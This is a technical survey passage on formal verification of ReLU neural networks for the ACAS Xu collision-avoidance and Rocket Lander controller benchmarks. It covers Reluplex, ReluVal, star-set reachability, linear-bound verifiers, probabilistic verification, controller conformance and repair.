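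Repair cannot succeed when no solution exists. Suppose the question is whether y can reach 1.5 for x between −1 and 1. Raising the first neuron's output to 1 forces x to be 1. The second neuron then has an input of −1 and must output 0, which leaves y at 1. Raising the second neuron's output to 1 instead forces x to be −1, which again leaves y at 1. Reluplex counts the repairs to each ReLU pair and, when the count reaches five, splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. Katz and colleagues chose this threshold by experiment. In this example y is at most 1 in both cases, so no x in the range makes y reach 1.5.

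Two further techniques reduce the number of splits. Reluplex uses the equations to tighten the limits on each variable during the search, which often shows that a ReLU can have only one state. In the ACAS Xu tests, splitting on about 10 percent of the ReLUs often determined the states of all the others. When the limits on a variable contradict each other, Reluplex also identifies which split caused the contradiction. If the fifth of eight nested splits was responsible, it undoes the last three at once without exploring their other branches.

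### Why the problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but a method that found counterexamples quickly in every case would also quickly solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

The proof shows that a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c", and the goal is to determine whether some choice of values makes every clause true. With k variables there are 2ᵏ choices, and every known method takes exponential time on the hardest puzzles.

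To build the network, let an input of 1 stand for true and 0 for false. "Not c" becomes 1 − c. The clause "a or b or not c" becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

If at least one of the three parts is true, the sum in the inner brackets is 1 or more, the ReLU outputs 0 and the clause has the value 1. Otherwise, the ReLU outputs 1 and the clause has the value 0. The network adds up the values of its n clauses. The total reaches n only if every clause is true, so the property "the total is always below n" has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

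One gap remains, because a network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. An extra output for each input x closes it:

x − ReLU(2x − 1).

For x between 0 and 1, this expression is zero only when x is 0 or 1, so the specification can require a counterexample to make it zero. Katz and colleagues instead use ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), for a very small ε, and require it to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, their condition also allows x = 0.5, but the conclusion still holds with the first expression.

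NP-completeness concerns the worst case. It means that no method can be fast on every network unless P = NP, but it does not determine how long a particular trained network will take to verify.

### What Reluplex found

The times below are totals over the networks in each row, as Katz and colleagues reported them in 2017. They are of historical interest only.

| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
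| 1 | Holds on 41 networks | 109.6 hours |
| 1 | No answer on 4 networks | Timeout |
| 2 | Holds on 1 network | 8 minutes |
| 2 | Violated on 35 networks | 22.9 hours |
| 3 | Holds on all 42 networks | 7.8 hours |
| 4 | Holds on all 42 networks | 3.5 hours |
| 5 | Holds | 5.4 hours |
| 6 | Holds | 50.1 hours |
| 7 | No answer | Timeout |
| 8 | Violated | 11.1 hours |
| 9 | Holds | 27.7 hours |
| 10 | Holds | 5.5 hours |

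Reluplex took about five minutes per network on average for property 4 and 2.7 hours for property 1, excluding four networks on which it did not finish. For property 1, it made about 1.5 million splits in total over the other 41 networks, a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. It also failed to solve property 7, the only property that covers a network's entire input range.

Reluplex found a counterexample to property 8, an input for which the network advised neither "clear of conflict" nor another weak left turn. This was a real fault, as the lookup table gave different advice for that input. Simulations had already revealed the discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to remove it.

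Some of the reported violations of property 2 were not real. Reluplex uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, because exact fractions would be at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds one millionth, but Katz and colleagues state that this does not guarantee soundness. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* reports that the counterexamples for N₄,₂ and N₅,₃ came from rounding errors and that both networks satisfy the property. That would leave 33 violations instead of 35.

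A separate experiment showed how quickly proof time grows with the size of the input set. Katz and colleagues took five points and tested whether one network would give the same advisory if every input could change by up to δ. At one of these points, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01, 221 seconds for 0.025, 1,331 seconds for 0.05 and 14,560 seconds for 0.1. Making δ ten times larger therefore made the proof take about 2,400 times as long.

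### Symbolic intervals and input splitting

*Formal Security Analysis* introduced the verifier ReluVal in 2018. ReluVal computes bounds on the outputs instead of using a solver, and it splits the input box into smaller boxes wherever the bounds are too loose.

ReluVal keeps track of the inputs that neurons share by using symbolic intervals, which store each neuron's lower and upper bounds as linear formulas in the network's inputs. For example, a network might receive a distance x between 4 and 6 and an angle y between 1 and 5. One hidden neuron computes 2x + 3y, another computes x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. The property to verify is that the output never exceeds 20.

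With plain intervals, the first neuron lies in [11, 27] and the second in [5, 11], so the output lies in [0, 22] and the property remains unproved. With symbolic intervals, ReluVal subtracts the formulas and gets x + 2y, which lies in [6, 16], and this proves the property.

Both neurons in this example are always active, so their ReLUs leave the formulas unchanged. If a neuron is always inactive, its formula becomes 0. A neuron whose input can have either sign is more difficult. ReluVal sets its lower bound to 0 and replaces its upper formula with that formula's maximum value, so the bounds no longer depend on the inputs.

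On the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), ReluVal has to replace both upper formulas and gets an upper bound of 2, no better than plain intervals give. Splitting therefore helps both by narrowing the ranges and by leaving fewer neurons whose sign is uncertain.

ReluVal uses these bounds in a branch-and-bound search. When the bounds don't settle a box, it tests a sample point, by default the centre, before halving the range of one input. It estimates how strongly the output responds to each input, multiplies this by the width of the input's range, and splits the input with the largest product. If the output only rises, or only falls, as an input increases across the box, ReluVal checks just the two ends of that input's range instead of splitting it. It also rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that floating-point errors cannot produce a false proof.

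Splitting the input ranges works well with five inputs. Halving every range once produces 2⁵ = 32 boxes, and halving every range four times produces about a million. Each box takes only a few matrix multiplications, and different processor cores can work on different boxes. For a 784-pixel image, halving every range once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶. ReluVal halves one input range at a time and stops as soon as the bounds are tight enough, so it needs far fewer boxes than a uniform grid.

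ReluVal settled property 1 on all 45 networks in a total of 4.1 hours, including the four that Reluplex had left open. It finished property 7 in 2.6 hours and property 10 in 11 seconds. Property 2 took much longer, 32.6 hours for 34 networks, although its input box is identical to that of property 1, so the difference must come from the output conditions. The limit in property 1 is so high that even loose bounds can prove it. Property 2 depends on how the scores compare with one another, and where two scores are close, the input box has to be split into very small pieces.

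The paper reports that ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex, but it does not state that both programs ran on the same machine. It also compares ReluVal with an attack, a program that searches for counterexamples by following the network's gradients from a starting point, and this comparison is more informative. In 40 cases with known counterexamples, ReluVal found all 40, while the attack found 24 with 50 random starting points and 6 with 10. A failed search by such an attack is therefore weak evidence that a property holds, even for a network with only five inputs.

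### Exact reachable sets

ReluVal computes a box that contains all the outputs. Another approach is to compute the exact set of outputs and check whether it overlaps the forbidden region. This requires a way to represent sets that needs little computation, even through many layers.

Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, use star sets. A star set consists of a centre c, a matrix V and a list of linear constraints Cα ≤ d. It contains every point

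x = c + Vα, where Cα ≤ d.

The vector α acts as a set of coordinates for the input region. For ACAS Xu it has five entries, one per input, even when x holds the values of all 50 neurons in a layer.

A layer with weights W and biases b turns c into Wc + b and V into WV, and the constraints stay the same. Cutting the set along a flat boundary adds one constraint and leaves c and V unchanged. Applying a layer is slow with ordinary polytopes, which are described directly by their flat sides, because a program has to convert between a list of sides and a list of corners. Zonotopes, which are star sets whose constraints form a box, make this step fast but cannot exactly represent one side of a cut shape.

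To pass a star set through one ReLU, the verifier first finds the range of that neuron's input. If the range is entirely positive, the set stays as it is. If it is entirely negative, the verifier sets that coordinate to zero in c and V. If the range includes both signs, the verifier splits the set at zero, leaves the positive part unchanged and sets the coordinate to zero in the negative part.

Suppose two neurons have inputs x₁ and x₂ that fill the square from −1 to 1 in both directions. Here c is zero, V is the identity matrix and α is simply (x₁, x₂). The first ReLU cuts the square down the middle. The right half stays, and the left half collapses onto the line x₁ = 0. The second ReLU cuts each of these again, giving four stars:

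| Constraint on α₁ | Constraint on α₂ | Set after both ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | The square from (0, 0) to (1, 1) |
| 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | The line from (0, 0) to (1, 0) |
| −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | The line from (0, 0) to (0, 1) |
| −1 to 0 | −1 to 0 | The point (0, 0) |

Each cut can double the number of stars, so N neurons can produce up to 2ᴺ of them. The actual number is usually far smaller, because earlier cuts determine the signs of later neurons' inputs. In the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the first cut separates positive from negative x, which also determines the sign of −x. The second neuron therefore needs no cut, and there are two stars instead of four. Both stars have outputs from 0 to 1, which is the network's exact output range.

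The constraints also show which inputs produce each output. In the last row of the table, a single output point still corresponds to a whole quarter of the input square. If a star overlaps the forbidden region, the verifier adds that region's limits to the constraints on α and obtains every input in that star that violates the property. Reluplex and ReluVal normally stop after finding one counterexample.

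An exact output set depends only on the network and the inputs, so one computation can be used to check several properties. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) represents the sets by their corners, edges and faces instead of by stars. It notes that results for property 1 can be reused for property 2 because both have the same input box.

Tran and colleagues also describe an approximate version, sound but not complete, that keeps a single star per layer. At an uncertain ReLU, it encloses the neuron's output y in a triangle instead of cutting the set. If the neuron's input z runs from l to u, the triangle is defined by y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). Each uncertain neuron adds one variable and three constraints instead of doubling the number of sets.

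Both versions are part of NNV, a MATLAB verification toolbox that also handles moving vehicles controlled by a network. In *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared the toolbox with other verifiers on properties 3 and 4, using all 45 networks and four cores of the same desktop computer. Each property holds on 42 networks and fails on three. Marabou is the successor to Reluplex.

| Method | Property 3: solved | Property 3: seconds | Property 4: solved | Property 4: seconds |
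|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 45 | 28,454 | 45 | 11,880 |
| Marabou | 45 | 19,466 | 45 | 8,470 |
| ReluVal | 45 | 416 | 45 | 27 |
| Exact stars | 45 | 1,371 | 45 | 470 |
| Approximate star | 29 | 52 | 32 | 19 |
| Zonotope | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

The exact star method was about 20 times faster than Reluplex but slower than ReluVal, which doesn't compute the full output set. The comparison covers only two of the easier properties. Times from different papers can't be compared directly. ReluVal took 416 seconds for property 3 in this comparison, but its own paper reports about 19,000 seconds for the same property, even though it tested three fewer networks.

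Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, made the exact method much faster while following the same paths through the network. Part of the gain came from processing the stars in a different order. NNV processes all the stars in one layer before moving to the next, while Bak and colleagues carry one star through to the output before returning to the others. On the 180 instances of properties 1 to 4, with a limit of ten minutes each, the layer-by-layer order solved about 90 and the new order about 120. Most of the difference came from violated properties, where a single star that reaches the forbidden region is enough to prove the violation. The new order also needs less memory, because fewer unfinished stars are stored at once.

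Another improvement makes it faster to find the range of each neuron's input. Finding this range for a star means solving linear optimisation problems, while for a zonotope it takes only a simple sum. The verifier can therefore use a zonotope that encloses the star to establish quickly that many neurons' inputs have a fixed sign, and solve the optimisation problems only for the rest. With all the improvements, the program solved all 180 instances, each in under ten minutes on a laptop. Bak and colleagues describe it as the first to do so, and report that it was more than 100 times faster than the original implementation in NNV.

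*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) identifies this program as nnenum. Later versions try rough enclosures before exact sets and remain complete, according to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). Performance depends on the implementation as well as the method. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) added star sets to a different program, but its exact analysis of property 2 timed out on three networks.

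Property 2 is difficult partly because its counterexamples can be hard to find. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes a search that moves between neighbouring regions of the input space, in each of which the network computes a single linear function. The search identified the networks that violate properties 3 and 4 in the first region it examined, but it identified most of those that violate property 2 only after visiting 10,000 regions.

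### Linear bounds on a graphics processor

ReluVal loses the link to the inputs whenever a neuron's sign is uncertain. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, repaired this weakness in Neurify, their successor to ReluVal. For a neuron whose input z runs from a negative limit l to a positive limit u, Neurify encloses the output between two parallel lines:

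uz/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For the two-neuron network, the lower lines x/2 and −x/2 add up to 0, and the upper lines, which are the same as in the earlier worked example, add up to 1. Neurify therefore finds that y lies between 0 and 1 without splitting.

Neurify answered all 178 ACAS Xu questions that Wang and colleagues posed about the ten properties and five additional ones, within the one-hour limit for each. The paper reports that Neurify was on average 20 times faster than ReluVal, but its ReluVal times match those in the earlier paper to the hundredth of a second, so they were probably copied rather than measured again.

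The verifier α,β-CROWN, which Li and colleagues apply to control problems, develops linear bounds further and runs them on a graphics processor (GPU). Suppose it has to prove that some margin is positive. It starts at the output, where the margin is a linear formula in the last hidden layer. It replaces each uncertain ReLU in the formula by a line, using the lower line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and the upper line if the coefficient is negative, because either choice can only reduce the result. It then substitutes the previous layer's weights and repeats until the formula contains only the network's inputs:

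margin ≥ a·x + k,

where the vector a and the number k come from the substitutions. The smallest value over a box with centre m and half-widths r is

a·m − Σ|aᵢ|rᵢ + k.

If this is positive, the property holds throughout the box. The calculation uses only matrix multiplications and additions, which a GPU can do for many boxes at once. The same procedure works for tanh, although suitable lines are harder to find.

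The α in the name refers to the slopes of the lower lines. For any slope α between 0 and 1, the line αz never rises above ReLU(z), so every such slope gives a valid bound. Some slopes give better bounds than others. In the two-neuron network, the slopes α₁ and α₂ give

y ≥ α₁x − α₂x = (α₁ − α₂)x.

Slopes of 1 and 0 give a lower bound of −1 on y over the whole range, while equal slopes give 0, the true minimum. The verifier adjusts the slopes to raise the bound by gradient ascent, a version of the method used to train networks. It can stop at any time because even poor slopes give a sound result.

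The β deals with splits on ReLUs. Suppose the verifier has assumed that the first neuron is active, so that x ≥ 0, and its current bound is y ≥ x. Over the original range from −1 to 1, this still gives only y ≥ −1, because the calculation ignores the assumption. For any β ≥ 0, however, βx cannot be negative on this branch, so subtracting it keeps the bound valid:

y ≥ x − βx.

At β = 1 the limit rises to 0. Each split ReLU has its own β, which the verifier adjusts together with the slopes. This lets it account for the splits without calling a linear solver for each branch, which would be hard to run efficiently on a GPU.

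For ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN uses a setting that splits the inputs instead of the ReLUs. The β terms drop out because there are no assumptions about individual neurons to enforce. The verifier computes bounds for a large batch of boxes at once and halves those it cannot settle. One of the tool's rules for choosing which input to halve is based on |aᵢ|rᵢ, a term in the bound formula that measures how much input i can lower the margin within the box. ReluVal similarly combines sensitivity with width.

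Improving the slopes takes many passes through the network, while halving a box takes only one new pass for each half. For small networks, using simple lines on many boxes is therefore often quicker than refining the lines on a few. α,β-CROWN in effect solves these instances the same way as ReluVal, but with tighter bounds and far more boxes at a time.

*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* reports that nnenum, which uses zonotopes and star sets, added CROWN-style linear bounds in 2024. This change also brought the two kinds of method closer together.

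### What made the benchmark tractable

The small number of inputs most helped methods that split the input box. Wang and colleagues tested ReluVal on networks that classify images of handwritten digits, with 784 inputs. Once each pixel could change by 5 or more brightness levels, ReluVal always ran out of time. With Neurify's tighter bounds, ReluVal solved about 15 percent more cases on average but still usually failed on larger ranges. Neurify itself, which splits on neurons for these networks, solved up to 65 percent more cases than ReluVal.

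Network size mattered too. Wang and colleagues ran Neurify with a one-hour limit on three digit classifiers with the same inputs but different numbers of neurons. It answered all 500 questions for the 48-neuron classifier, but failed on 35 of the 500 with 100 neurons and on 137 with 1,024. It failed on none of the 178 ACAS Xu questions, even though those networks have 300 neurons, so the number of neurons cannot explain the difficulty by itself. The questions also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ACAS Xu networks having only five inputs.

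The test of NNV on property 3 gives the clearest evidence that tighter bounds helped, because it compared methods on the same networks, inputs and computer. Without splitting, NNV proved the property on 2 of the 42 networks where it holds when it used zonotopes, and on 29 when it used the tighter approximate stars. The other 13 needed exact sets or splitting.

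## The rocket-landing controllers

The Rocket Lander networks steer a simulated rocket with direct commands, rather than choosing among advisories as the ACAS Xu networks do. Each has a third as many neurons as an ACAS Xu network, but nine inputs instead of five. Researchers have used them more to estimate the probability of a violation and to repair networks that violate a property than to compare verifiers on whether a property holds.

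### The task and the networks

The simulation shows the first stage of a Falcon 9, SpaceX's reusable rocket, descending to a platform at sea that moves horizontally. The controller has to land the rocket on the centre of the platform without letting it fall over or crash. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, describe three commands, which the controller computes from the network's final values y₁, y₂ and y₃:

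| Command | Range | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Main engine power, F_E | 0 to 1 | 0.5 tanh(y₁) + 0.5 |
| Nozzle angle relative to the rocket's body, φ | −15° to 15° | 15° × tanh(y₂) |
| Side thrusters near the top, F_S | −1 (right thruster at full power) to 1 (left thruster at full power) | tanh(y₃) |

Six of the nine inputs are the rocket's horizontal and vertical position relative to the landing point (x and y), its horizontal and vertical velocities (v_x and v_y), its tilt (θ) and its rotation rate (ω). The other three are the previous commands, F_E′, φ′ and F_S′, which Yang and colleagues added to improve the controllers' performance.

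The network has five hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons each and 1,943 weights and biases, about a seventh as many as an ACAS Xu network. The tanh at the output keeps each command within its range. It does not change the sign of y₂ or y₃, and the benchmark's two properties depend only on those signs, so Yang and colleagues leave it out and verify a pure ReLU network. This would not work for a network with tanh in its hidden layers.

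The additional inputs matter most to a verifier that splits the input box. Halving every range once produces 2⁹ = 512 boxes, compared with 32 for ACAS Xu, and halving every range twice produces 262,144, compared with 1,024. The outputs differ too, since an ACAS Xu score matters mainly in comparison with the other four, whereas nozzle angles of 3° and 12° have different physical effects.

Reuben Ferrante wrote the original simulator, according to Vogel and Maltezos, who adapted it for a university course (*Source code for do_dpc.environments.legacy_coco_rocket.rocketlander*). Ecosyste.ms' *rocket-lander*, an index entry for the code, lists August 2017 as the creation date. A description reposted in racer.lt's *Vertical rocket landing simulation and control* gives the rocket's mass and thrust as estimates scaled to fit the simulation, so the model only approximates a Falcon 9.

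Yang and colleagues appear to have been the first to use the simulator for verification, in an August 2021 preprint. They trained several controllers by deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a reinforcement-learning method that tries out commands and adjusts a network's weights to increase the total reward. After 1,000 simulated flights each, three of the controllers violated at least one property, and these three became the test cases.

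Later work on probabilistic verification uses networks with the same architecture and properties. Three of Yang's co-authors also worked on the first of these methods, ProbStar, so the networks may well be the same, but a shared architecture does not prove that their weights match. Other papers on "rocket landing" use different controllers. *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers* (Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar, 2024) studies a rocket that moves only vertically and whose controller has two inputs and outputs one command.

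### Two properties about tilt

Both properties concern a rocket that is leaning and still tipping further over. A negative tilt is a lean to the right.

| | Property 1: leaning right | Property 2: leaning left |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt θ | −20° to −6° | 6° to 20° |
| Rotation rate ω | Below 0 | 0 or above |
| Previous nozzle angle φ′ | 0° or below | 0° or above |
| Previous side thrust F_S′ | 0 or below | 0 or above |
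| Required command | φ < 0 or F_S < 0 | φ > 0 or F_S > 0 |

Both corrections permitted in property 1 turn the rocket back towards upright. A negative F_S fires the right thruster, which pushes the top of the rocket to the left. A negative φ swings the main engine so that it pushes the bottom to the right, back under the top. Because of the limits on the previous commands, the property applies only when the controller was already correcting the lean or was not adding to it. In these cases, the controller violates the property if it makes neither correction while the rocket is still tipping over. Property 2 is the same with left and right reversed.

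Yang and colleagues do not explain the limits of 6° and 20°. Smaller tilts are probably exempt because a rocket has to lean a little to move sideways towards the platform.

Property 1 is weak because one correction of any size satisfies it. A controller could satisfy it by setting the nozzle to −0.01°, even if it ran the main engine at almost no power and fired the left thruster fully, which would tip the rocket further to the right. The property also does not apply if the previous nozzle angle was positive, although a rocket already steering the wrong way needs a correction at least as much.

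Neither property limits position, velocity or previous engine power. Exact reachability analysis needs a bounded input set, so Yang and colleagues took the missing limits from the range of states the original controller explored in training. A proof does not cover speeds or positions outside that range, and separately trained controllers may have different ranges. Anyone repeating the test therefore needs the input limits as well as the network.

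Proving both properties does not show that the rocket lands. A controller that kept the main engine almost off and used the side thrusters to correct every lean could satisfy both and still let the rocket fall upright into the sea. Both properties are open-loop, and *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) points out that extending such guarantees over time requires a model of the system's motion. For Rocket Lander, the model would have to include the moving platform and the contact at touchdown. The simulator computes these with Box2D, a general physics engine that is much harder to analyse than a short set of equations.

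### The probability of a violation

A verifier returns "violated" whether the faulty inputs fill half the input box or a tiny corner of it. One way to tell these cases apart is to compute the share of the box that violates the property, which treats all inputs as equally likely. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) does this for ACAS Xu property 2 on three networks. Within an hour, its upper and lower bounds on the violation rate were less than 0.7 percentage points apart. An earlier program that computes the rate exactly needed at least four hours.

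For a flying vehicle, it is often more realistic to assume that the true state is near the measured one, with small errors more likely than large ones. ProbStar, introduced in 2023, therefore gives the inputs a normal distribution. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) defines a ProbStar as a star set whose coordinates α follow a multivariate normal distribution. The ProbStar's probability is the chance that an α drawn from this distribution satisfies the set's constraints.

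Splitting a star at a ReLU leaves the distribution of α unchanged, so each output star still determines the probability of the inputs that produced it. The verifier computes the probability of the part of each star in the forbidden region and sums the results.

For the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), suppose x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and y must not exceed 1. One star covers x ≥ 0 and the other covers x ≤ 0. The property is violated where x > 1 in the first star and where x < −1 in the second. Each region has a probability of about 0.023, so the property fails with a probability of about 0.046. With many inputs and slanted constraints, the probabilities have no such simple formula, and the program has to compute them numerically.

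*StarV*, the tool by Tran, Choi and colleagues that implements ProbStar, can calculate the probability exactly or approximate it with less computation. The exact version follows every star through the network. The approximate version discards stars whose probability falls below a chosen threshold. Since a discarded star may be safe or unsafe, this version gives a range for the probability instead of a single value. Both versions require piecewise linear activation functions such as ReLU.

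Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, divide the input space into boxes instead, which they call probabilistic hulls. If the inputs vary independently, the probability of a box is a simple product:

P(H) = Π [Φ((bᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ) − Φ((aᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)].

Here, input i ranges from aᵢ to bᵢ in the box and has mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The method starts with one box that contains nearly all the probability and repeats four steps:

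1. It takes the undecided box with the highest probability.
2. It runs the network on random points in the box. If some outputs are safe and others are unsafe, it draws more points and favours those whose outputs are close to the limit.
3. It fits a regression tree to the points. The tree divides the box by a series of cuts, such as "tilt above 9°", chosen so that the points in each piece have similar outputs.
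4. It computes linear bounds for each piece with CROWN, the method on which α,β-CROWN builds, and marks the piece as safe, unsafe or undecided.

The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability that the property holds, and one minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. The random points only help to choose the cuts, so an unlucky sample slows the method but doesn't make the bounds wrong.

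Li and colleagues compared the two methods on property 2 for nine ACAS Xu networks. The table gives the resulting range for the probability that the property holds.

| Network | ProbStar: range | ProbStar: seconds | Hulls: range | Hulls: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₁,₆ | 0.9337–0.9972 | 316 | 0.9847–1.0000 | 47 |
| N₂,₂ | 0.8925–0.9804 | 430 | 0.9241–0.9916 | 241 |
| N₂,₉ | 0.8796–0.9997 | 747 | 0.9540–0.9999 | 249 |
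| N₃,₁ | 0.9139–0.9695 | 274 | 0.9233–0.9721 | 190 |
| N₃,₆ | 0.8797–0.9792 | 577 | 0.9150–0.9822 | 360 |
| N₃,₇ | 0.9116–0.9977 | 465 | 0.9236–0.9999 | 386 |
| N₄,₁ | 0.9150–0.9990 | 347 | 0.9617–1.0000 | 155 |
| N₄,₇ | 0.8785–0.9792 | 436 | 0.9134–0.9793 | 382 |
| N₅,₃ | 0.9540–1.0000 | 145 | 0.9734–1.0000 | 81 |

The hull method gave a narrower range for every network, but the improvement came entirely from the lower bound. ProbStar had the tighter upper bound on eight of the nine networks, so it proved a higher minimum probability of violation. For N₂,₂, that minimum was 2 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for the hull method. This is likely because a star can follow the exact shape of a thin unsafe region, whereas a box counts as unsafe only if every point in it is unsafe.

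The hull method was also faster, but it ran on a graphics processor, while ProbStar ran on an ordinary processor. Li and colleagues also chose their settings after trying 250 combinations on N₁,₆, the network on which their range was narrowest. A simple branch-and-bound method that always halves the longest side failed to finish within two hours on any of the nine. This is consistent with the faster result from 2024, which used equally likely inputs and a different implementation.

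Li and colleagues write that a network violates the property if it gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score, which would make it the chosen advisory. In the original, the violation is giving it the highest score. The mistake is probably only in the text, because the numbers fit the original better. N₁,₆ applies when there is no previous alert, so it should usually advise "clear of conflict" for a distant, slow intruder. It would therefore fail the restated property most of the time, instead of passing with a probability of at least 0.98.

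Both methods leave much more of the probability unclassified on the rocket controllers. The table gives the width of each range, which is the share of probability the method could not classify as safe or unsafe, and the running times without parallel processing.

| Network | Property | ProbStar: width | ProbStar: seconds | Hulls: width | Hulls: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.715 | 418 | 0.651 | 172 |
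| 0 | 2 | 0.832 | 598 | 0.263 | 85 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.554 | 438 | 0.230 | 71 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.357 | 320 | 0.079 | 23 |

A width of 0.651 covers nearly two thirds of the range from 0 to 1, which is too wide to be of much use in judging a controller. Part of the reason is that the hull method stopped once no undecided box had a probability above 0.001, a coarser threshold than the 0.00001 used for ACAS Xu. Even so, at least 650 undecided boxes must have remained in the worst case.

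The number of inputs matters as well. In a separate test, Li and colleagues replaced their rule for choosing cuts with one that always splits the longest side. The average width rose from about 0.034 to 0.065 for ACAS Xu and from about 0.25 to 0.92 for the rocket. With nine inputs, most cuts along the longest side evidently do little to separate safe commands from unsafe ones.

### Comparing two controllers for the same rocket

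Engineers often retrain a controller when they have new data, and repeating the whole safety proof for each version takes a lot of computation. Habeeb and colleagues look for a way to reuse the old proof. If the rocket always stays more than a certain distance from every unsafe state under the old controller, and the new controller never moves it further than that distance from its original path, then the new controller is safe too.

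It is not enough to check that the two networks give similar outputs for the same input. After the first step, slightly different commands have put the two rockets in slightly different states, so the networks no longer receive the same input. Habeeb and colleagues therefore call two controllers K₁ and K₂ (L, ε)-conformant if, for every pair of inputs x₁ and x₂ in a chosen range,

‖K₁(x₁) − K₂(x₂)‖ ≤ L‖x₁ − x₂‖ + ε,

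where ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The number ε limits the difference for identical inputs, and L limits how fast it grows as the inputs move apart.

An ordinary verifier can check this condition on a merged network that contains both controllers. The merged network takes x₁ and x₂ as inputs and outputs the difference δ between them and the difference γ between the controllers' commands. It computes absolute differences using the identity |a − b| = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), as in the two-neuron example. The verifier searches for an input with γ ≥ Lδ + ε. If it proves that none exists, the controllers are conformant.

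The merged network has twice as many inputs as either controller. It has four inputs for the vertical rocket but would have 18 for two Rocket Lander controllers, and halving each input range once would then produce 262,144 boxes.

The next step is to find out how far apart the two rockets can drift. The vertical rocket has a position p, its height above the ground, and a downward velocity v, and it follows the linear rule xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ, where u is the thrust. Let dₖ be the difference between the two rockets' states after k steps. The rule of motion and the conformance condition together give

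dₖ₊₁ ≤ ‖A‖dₖ + ‖B‖(Ldₖ + ε) = r dₖ + ‖B‖ε, with r = ‖A‖ + ‖B‖L.

Both rockets start from the same state, so d₀ = 0. Adding up the steps as a geometric series gives

dₖ ≤ ‖B‖ε(1 − rᵏ)/(1 − r) if r is not 1.

The bound levels off if r is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. For the rocket, ‖A‖ is 1.001 and ‖B‖ is 0.1, so r exceeds 1 for every positive L. With L = 1 and ε = 2, the formula limits the difference to 3.2 after 10 steps and to about 30,000 after 100. The second limit is useless because the rocket starts at a height of 60 with a velocity of 40, and 100 steps last a tenth of a second.

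Habeeb and colleagues tried a second system in which ‖A‖ is 0.801. Its limit is 1.3 after 10 steps and never exceeds about 2.0. However, this system does not describe a rocket in flight, because it multiplies both position and velocity by 0.8 every thousandth of a second before adding the other effects. In simulations of both systems, the differences were always smaller than the limits.

The conformance checks were practical. Habeeb and colleagues trained five controllers with between 900 and 1,600 hidden neurons, far more than a Rocket Lander network has, and used the verifier nnenum to compare every pair. When two controllers were not conformant, nnenum usually found a counterexample within seconds, but it took longer to prove conformance. The checks covered velocities from 0 to 40, while training flights began at 40 to 55, so a successful check does not cover the fastest part of the descent.

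### Repairing a controller

Yang and colleagues use the unsafe inputs that an exact verifier finds to repair a network in rounds. In each round, they compute the regions of unsafe inputs, retrain the network on the corners of those regions and verify it again. They use the corners because the network is linear on each region, so the worst violation always occurs at a corner. Repair ends when the network satisfies all the properties and still performs well enough.

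How the networks are retrained depends on whether correct answers are available. Yang and colleagues first repaired networks for HorizontalCAS, a collision-avoidance system related to ACAS Xu with public training data. Of the 45 networks they trained, 11 violated at least one of three properties adapted from the ACAS Xu set. For each unsafe corner, they changed the scores just enough to satisfy the property, then added the corner with its corrected scores to the training data. All 11 networks passed after 2 to 14 rounds, nine of them in less than a minute. Their accuracy changed by between −0.31 and +2.25 percentage points.

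There is no table of correct commands for the rocket, so Yang and colleagues started a simulated flight from each unsafe corner and penalized the controller 30 points whenever it issued a forbidden command. They mixed these flights with older ones during retraining so that the controller would keep its ability to land. They repaired each of the three faulty controllers five times, and all 15 attempts produced a network that provably satisfies both tilt properties. Each attempt took two to six rounds and 5 to 44 minutes.

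Much of that time went into verification. To speed it up, Yang and colleagues first enclosed each intermediate set in a rough approximation and discarded the set if the whole approximation was safe. They analyzed only the remaining sets exactly. This made the analysis of the rocket controllers 4.7 times faster on average and reduced its memory use by almost two thirds.

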